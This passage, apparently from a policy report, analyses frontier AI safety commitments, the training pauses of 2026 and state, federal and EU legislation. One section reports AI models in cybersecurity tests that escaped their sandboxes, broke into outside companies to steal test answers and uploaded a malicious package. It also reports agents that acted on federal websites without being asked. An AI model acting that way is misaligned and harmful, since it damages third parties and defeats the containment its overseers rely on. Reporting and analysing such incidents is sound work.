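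In the first systematic check, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They applied these to all 16 signers, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

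The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the lower figure is consistent with the companies' scores. None of the other five scored above 66.7 percent, so the average for all 16 must be below 21 percent.

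These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details from thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study therefore shows that, for about half of what companies promised, the public could not tell whether they had kept their word. That is a serious defect in a promise meant to substitute for a law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same gap in its first decade, but researchers could use emissions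 reports that the law required factories to file.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the main promise was to publish a document. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signers. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on the list. Four companies had joined the pledge since Seoul.

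It is harder to establish whether the publishers follow their frameworks. OpenAI faced its first prominent dispute over this in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Outside experts said the company had released it without the required protections against a model that deceives its developers. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not been shown to have that ability. Since January, a California law had required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties from any that did not.

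### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones in 2023, when nobody knew much about how to measure dangerous abilities, and some revisions have extended them to cover more risks. By its third version, Google DeepMind's framework covered models that manipulate people or work against their developers' intentions.

Two other revisions weakened promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a broader commitment from its original policy, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did.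 Under the policy's third version, its duty to delay depends partly on whether it is ahead of them. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Brad Smith of Microsoft had reasoned similarly about facial recognition, but concluded that governments should pass a law to bind everyone. Using the argument to soften a stop rule makes the rule weakest when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every developer promises to stop only when it has a comfortable lead or its rivals are equally careful, they can all keep their promises without any of them stopping.

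OpenAI has also separated its voluntary promises from its legal duties. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what laws such as the EU's AI Act require, while its older framework still describes its own approach. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so breaking the voluntary stop rule would not necessarily break the legal one.

### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep programs away from other systems. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers.

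Several safety experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet OpenAI's own definition of a Critical ability. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. He also pointed out that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not say whether the threshold had been crossed, and promised a technical report after its review.

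Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*. An outside partner was running the tests, and someone had failed to isolate the test environment from the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

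By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In an assessment published that month, it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had separately reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during one of the institute's tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence of a live connection.

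Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, if each involved a single run. At that rate, a developer who did 1,000 test runs would see no incident about 98 percent of the time. Finding no incidents in a test of ordinary size would therefore have provided little evidence about this danger.

These incidents show that laboratory tests of AI models can cause harm, whereas for facial recognition they were the safe alternative to operational trials. A test of whether a model can break into computers is safe only if the sandbox contains the model. When the sandbox fails, the test becomes an operational trial on companies that do not know they are taking part. Iterative deployment does not prevent this, because the harm came either before the developer had decided whether to release the model, or from a released model doing something in a test that its developer had not intended.

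Developers still need to test their models to learn what they can do, and without these tests they might have learned it from a criminal's attack. But the July incidents show that even a test must meet conditions that someone checks beforehand, such as proof that the environment has no route to the internet.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses or delays in training between August and November.

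| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and a possibly Critical model |
| By September 2 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents during tests |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A model under training reached the internet |
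| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment, with no incident |

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model in development, is the best evidence that a voluntary stop rule can work. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI then disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused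 AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

OpenAI adopted the safeguards without being certain that Astra was Critical. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if monitors could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false.

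But the halt was partial, as OpenAI continued smaller training runs and the parts of Astra's training that met the new security requirements. In the same statement, it announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that models were by then reaching thresholds OpenAI had mostly written in 2023. Revising a stop rule just as it takes effect is risky even if the new rule is stricter, because the company could as easily have loosened it. OpenAI could avoid this problem by applying new thresholds only to models whose training has not yet begun.

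On August 19, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents of late July. It had also moved about 150 engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

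OpenAI paused training a second time after a smaller escape. On September 20 a model in a training sandbox got through a gap in the internet filters and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, which suggests that the August changes had helped somewhat. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had more safeguards, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The same day it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on October 1.

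OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough, and the American government showed no interest in making that decision. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because he wanted to keep its lead over China.

OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, delaying its release in late September. The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks. The company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would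 move the burden of proof from those who want a halt to those who want to continue, the reverse of Gikay's incremental method.

### Six weeks, or three days

Anthropic's delay in November was different because nothing had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require more security and better alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. So it moved pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

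In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

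A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by waiting six weeks, which is a real commercial sacrifice. But the world gains far less time, because the company's researchers keep working and its competitors keep training. The sacrifice is evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, but it is a poor measure of how much safer the wait made anyone.

Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued for the whole period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and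 found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Longer waits help less than one might expect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates come from one model and have wide margins of error. Lifland's group also has a position to defend, since it wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar verdict without a model. He had earlier compared the race to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour, and in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he likened the 14-day wait to slowing to 85.

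Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wrote, however, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. His alternative is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and market pressure makes the others copy them. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of some safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic can only set this example by racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to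 race too.

Amodei's critics also point to his commercial interests. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Amodei was worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. The shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before he announced the training delay. Investors might welcome evidence of caution after a summer of break-ins, or dislike a delay to the next product, so the timing alone does not establish his motive.

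By then many people inside the industry accepted Pichai's objection that companies could not pause effectively one by one. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, with a credible way to show that each laboratory had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures, including Amodei's. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They wanted the means to pause later, rather than the immediate pause that the signers of the 2023 open letter had wanted.

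Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions. The Paris Call does not provide this, since it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Anthropic's next training run is due to begin in January, and Amodei has said the company will postpone it again if necessary, which Anthropic itself will decide.

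## Frontier AI companies and binding law, 2023–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume training in 2026. Both had said for years that governments should regulate frontier AI. Their responses to particular bills show what kind of regulation they would accept. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and later argued against it. Anthropic asked California to soften a strict bill, backed milder state laws, and in June 2026 called for stronger federal powers. It then circulated a draft bill that AI safety advocates considered too weak.

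### OpenAI's requests in Washington and Brussels

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no license. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed creating a new agency.

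A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the EU's draft AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament took a similar view in the text it adopted in June 2023, but added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

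OpenAI asked for strict rules in Washington, where nobody had yet written a bill, and for softer ones in Brussels, where lawmakers were close to passing one. These requests do not strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licenses for more powerful future systems, while the European dispute concerned products already on sale. Altman later dropped the request for licensing, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

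### The strict California bill

In 2024, California came close to banning the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says California’s Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*, developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, and file a statement of compliance with the attorney general, who could sue them.

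Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In its letter to Wiener, it asked the state to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" toward deterrence. Developers would write their own safety plans and face serious penalties if a bad plan led to a disaster. This would have avoided writing immature safety methods into law. But deterrence weakens when a disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more from a $200 billion catastrophe than from a $20 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one.

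Legislators dropped a planned new agency and restricted the penalties that the state could seek before any harm occurred. On August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the company's own version and the original. Anthropic said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

In a letter sent the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and said it supported federal regulation instead. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. Google and Meta also objected, according to ThePrint, and Meta said the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

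The US Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and complained that they would duplicate federal efforts. One of those efforts was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five months after the Chamber's letter.

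Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public false confidence, because smaller models in sensitive uses might be just as dangerous.

### The milder laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* credits their report with shaping Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which focused on disclosure and whistleblower protection. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, although it would have preferred a federal law. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

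In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version, which lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. Afterward OpenAI praised the law for creating "a critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government, in a statement quoted by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025).

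According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators amended SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed a requirement for outside audits. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it could impose fines of millions of dollars for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and signed it that December, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI.

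| Bill | Company | Position | Change it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautious approval | Penalties mainly after harm, no new agency | Legislators made many of the changes, then the governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed | Federal rules instead | Veto, but no federal law |
| SB 1047 | Google and Meta | Critical | Lighter burdens on developers | Veto |
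| SB 1047 | xAI (Musk) | Supported | None | Veto |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed | A federal law eventually | State law passed |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Welcomed it after it passed | Credit for EU or federal agreements | A narrow version, for incident reports |
| SB 53 | Meta | Welcomed it after it passed | Alignment with federal rules | As for OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic | Criticized the first version, supported the last | Smaller fines | Granted |
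| RAISE Act | OpenAI | Supported the last version | One federal standard | No federal law by December 2026 |

The vetoed bill would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, but under both laws that passed, each developer sets its own limits.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
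| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

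SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The law also lets a developer loosen its safety plan, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quoted Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things". The companies were already publishing safety plans, but before SB 53 they had no legal duty to follow those plans or to report incidents to the state.

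### Europe's code and its delays

In November 2023, when the AI Act was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules for such models. Lawmakers kept binding duties but let companies show compliance by following a code of practice.

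The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). Developers must define unacceptable levels of risk, report serious incidents, and assess each model before release, usually with help from outside evaluators.

| Company | Response to the code | Change it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
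| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | None as a condition of signing | The duties took effect in August 2025 |
| Google | Signed, with objections | Looser rules on copyright, approvals and trade secrets | It signed without them |
| Mistral | Signed | A two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties | Delay for high-risk systems only |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Weaker copyright rules | It must show in another way that it obeys the rest of the law |
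| Meta | Refused | Fewer duties beyond those in the Act | It must still obey the Act |

Signing the code was voluntary, but complying with the law behind it is mandatory. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers meet the definition of binding oversight much better than California's law does.

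The high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, have fared worse. They were due in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, said the EU should wait until it better understood the drawbacks. Draghi had no AI products to sell, and his argument was close to the case for testing first and regulating later.

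In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to those dates in May 2026. The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. But companies were already selling the systems, and the delay let them continue for at least 16 more months without those duties.

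### The campaign to override the states

American companies that disliked state laws could also ask Congress for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to seek preemption, warning that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). OpenAI suggested that developers could instead cooperate voluntarily with the federal government.

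Congressional Republicans soon put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a tax bill, without adding any federal safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, called the freeze the "correct small government position", but that some conservative House Republicans vowed to oppose it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the freeze and asked for a national transparency standard, pointing out that leading laboratories published their safety policies though no law required them to, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

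By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pushing again to block state AI rules (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules*, 2025). President Trump called for a single federal standard in November, and Republican leaders tried to add preemption to a defense bill. When that failed, he issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule.

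Both sides also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* had already put the fight over states' rights at $150 million in December 2025.

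### OpenAI's federal plan

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the text and comments on each provision. OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois and then override the states. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release.

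OpenAI's proposal would make the evaluation mandatory, but the center could only give an opinion, not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In 2023, Altman had asked for an agency that could take away a developer's license.

Khan, of the research group Institute for Security and Technology, worries most that preemption would remove working state laws before anyone could enforce the federal replacement. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the center would need years to develop tests for some of the risks. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent was ready. Khan also credits OpenAI with supporting liability for severe harm without a blanket exemption, a principle that would give the plan some force if Congress turned it into a workable rule.

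In *The State AI Law War*, Tokmakov (July 2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying hard for state laws, but for opposite kinds. OpenAI's plan called for matching state laws, so that Congress could adopt their terms in a federal law that replaced them.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have overridden many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After seven weeks of comments, they narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. One Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that an AI system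 had escaped its developer's test environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's federal proposal appeared eight days after OpenAI's and went further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company's position had changed. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, to give legislators evidence for writing targeted rules later. He cited the Collingridge dilemma as one reason regulation is difficult. He argued that the dangers were now plain and that the government should be able to block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

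This is a version of testing first and regulating later that includes a legal duty to disclose from the start, the kind of early law Casper and his colleagues recommend. Amodei also said publicly that the time for binding rules had come, as advocates of regulating later often promise to do.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft represented Anthropic's June proposals, which the company called "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The table compares the draft with the June framework as summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

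| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Who decides | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, after the Commerce Department makes its case |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified, with government and industry developing standards | Registered with the Commerce Department, without licenses or official standards |
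| State frontier laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden |
| Later changes | Government could start lightly and tighten the rules | Congress would have to pass a new law |

The draft takes its thresholds from California's laws. SB 53 uses similar figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene and also requires that the danger be imminent. If a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people at some unknown time, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent.

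*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected the main objections to the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers would pay the evaluators, though payment would not depend on a good result. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order blocking a model harder to get than it is today.

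Some of the draft's rules are stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. The first two respond directly to the summer's break-ins.

Anthropic also had a reason, largely unrelated to avoiding safety rules, to limit the government's discretion. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A company in that position might fear that officials with a broad power to block models would use it as punishment. Hashim accepts that this explains much of the draft, but thinks Anthropic put its own protection ahead of the public's. A court hearing is a sensible safeguard against arbitrary orders, but the risk of such orders does not explain why evaluators should need no license, or why the Commerce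 Department should never be able to set standards for them.

Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite the section on preemption. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. On December 7 Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. This makes the draft weaker evidence of Amodei's views. But the company had defended it as its policy in October, and members of Congress could not have known that its chief executive had not read it.

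By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law setting safety duties for frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft from September that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. Federal testing before release remained voluntary.

### When a broken promise is deception

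The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act on some of the companies' promises because it enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their choices. It does not need an AI law or proof that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The commission used this power in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The settlement required the company to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

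The FTC could make a similar case against an AI developer that promised customers not to release a model without certain safeguards and then released one anyway. But it would be harder to prove that a promise about catastrophic risk affected anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before it acts. For a first deception, the commission usually obtains an order about future conduct, and the company faces fines only if it breaks that order. Relying on this power alone would also reward companies for making few or vague promises, since those are harder to break.

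In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force changes in how it designs its models. The inquiries are not evidence that either company deceived anyone.

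### Did voluntary frameworks lead to law or delay it?

The dates support the claim that legislators wrote voluntary safety frameworks into law. Developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023. The EU's code required signers to have one from August 2025, SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow one from January 2026, and New York copied the requirement. CSIS, an American think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Without the voluntary frameworks, legislators would have had to define a safety framework without an existing example.

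There is also evidence that people used voluntary measures as a reason not to legislate. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of detailed legal duties in 2023. OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in March 2025 while asking for relief from state laws, and that August it asked California to accept voluntary agreements as a substitute for complying with state requirements. None of these proposals fully succeeded. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in 2025 that the law should require disclosure because companies could abandon voluntary disclosure. The White House also said in 2023 that its voluntary commitments would not remove the need for new laws, as Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* noted.

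The risk of delay would be greater if Congress both turned the existing frameworks into federal law and barred the states from requiring more. Limits that companies first wrote for themselves in 2023 could then become the most that any American government required. The leaked draft would have had much of this effect.

Company lobbying is only one possible reason why stricter laws failed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that she felt obliged to raise her concerns about SB 1047 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed the bill. Newsom therefore had support within his own party for a veto, whatever the companies told him. Some academics and open-source developers also opposed the bill. Party politics also explains the fight over preemption poorly. Republican leaders promoted preemption, but nearly every Republican senator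 voted to remove the ten-year freeze, and Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored a narrower version.

Competition with China probably made federal politicians more reluctant to restrict AI. In its 2026 framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it matters to foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. OpenAI also cited competition with China when it argued against SB 1047. But Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors and still backed SB 53, so that competition alone cannot explain why the two companies took different sides.

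## Trials that a regulator can stop

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether the American government should be able to block a frontier model. Governments can already block some other products whose effects become clear only when people use them. A company has to test a new medicine on people before selling it, and has to test driverless cars on public roads before running them as taxis in California. In both cases a regulator can refuse permission for the test or end it.

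### How medicines regulators handle the seller's interest

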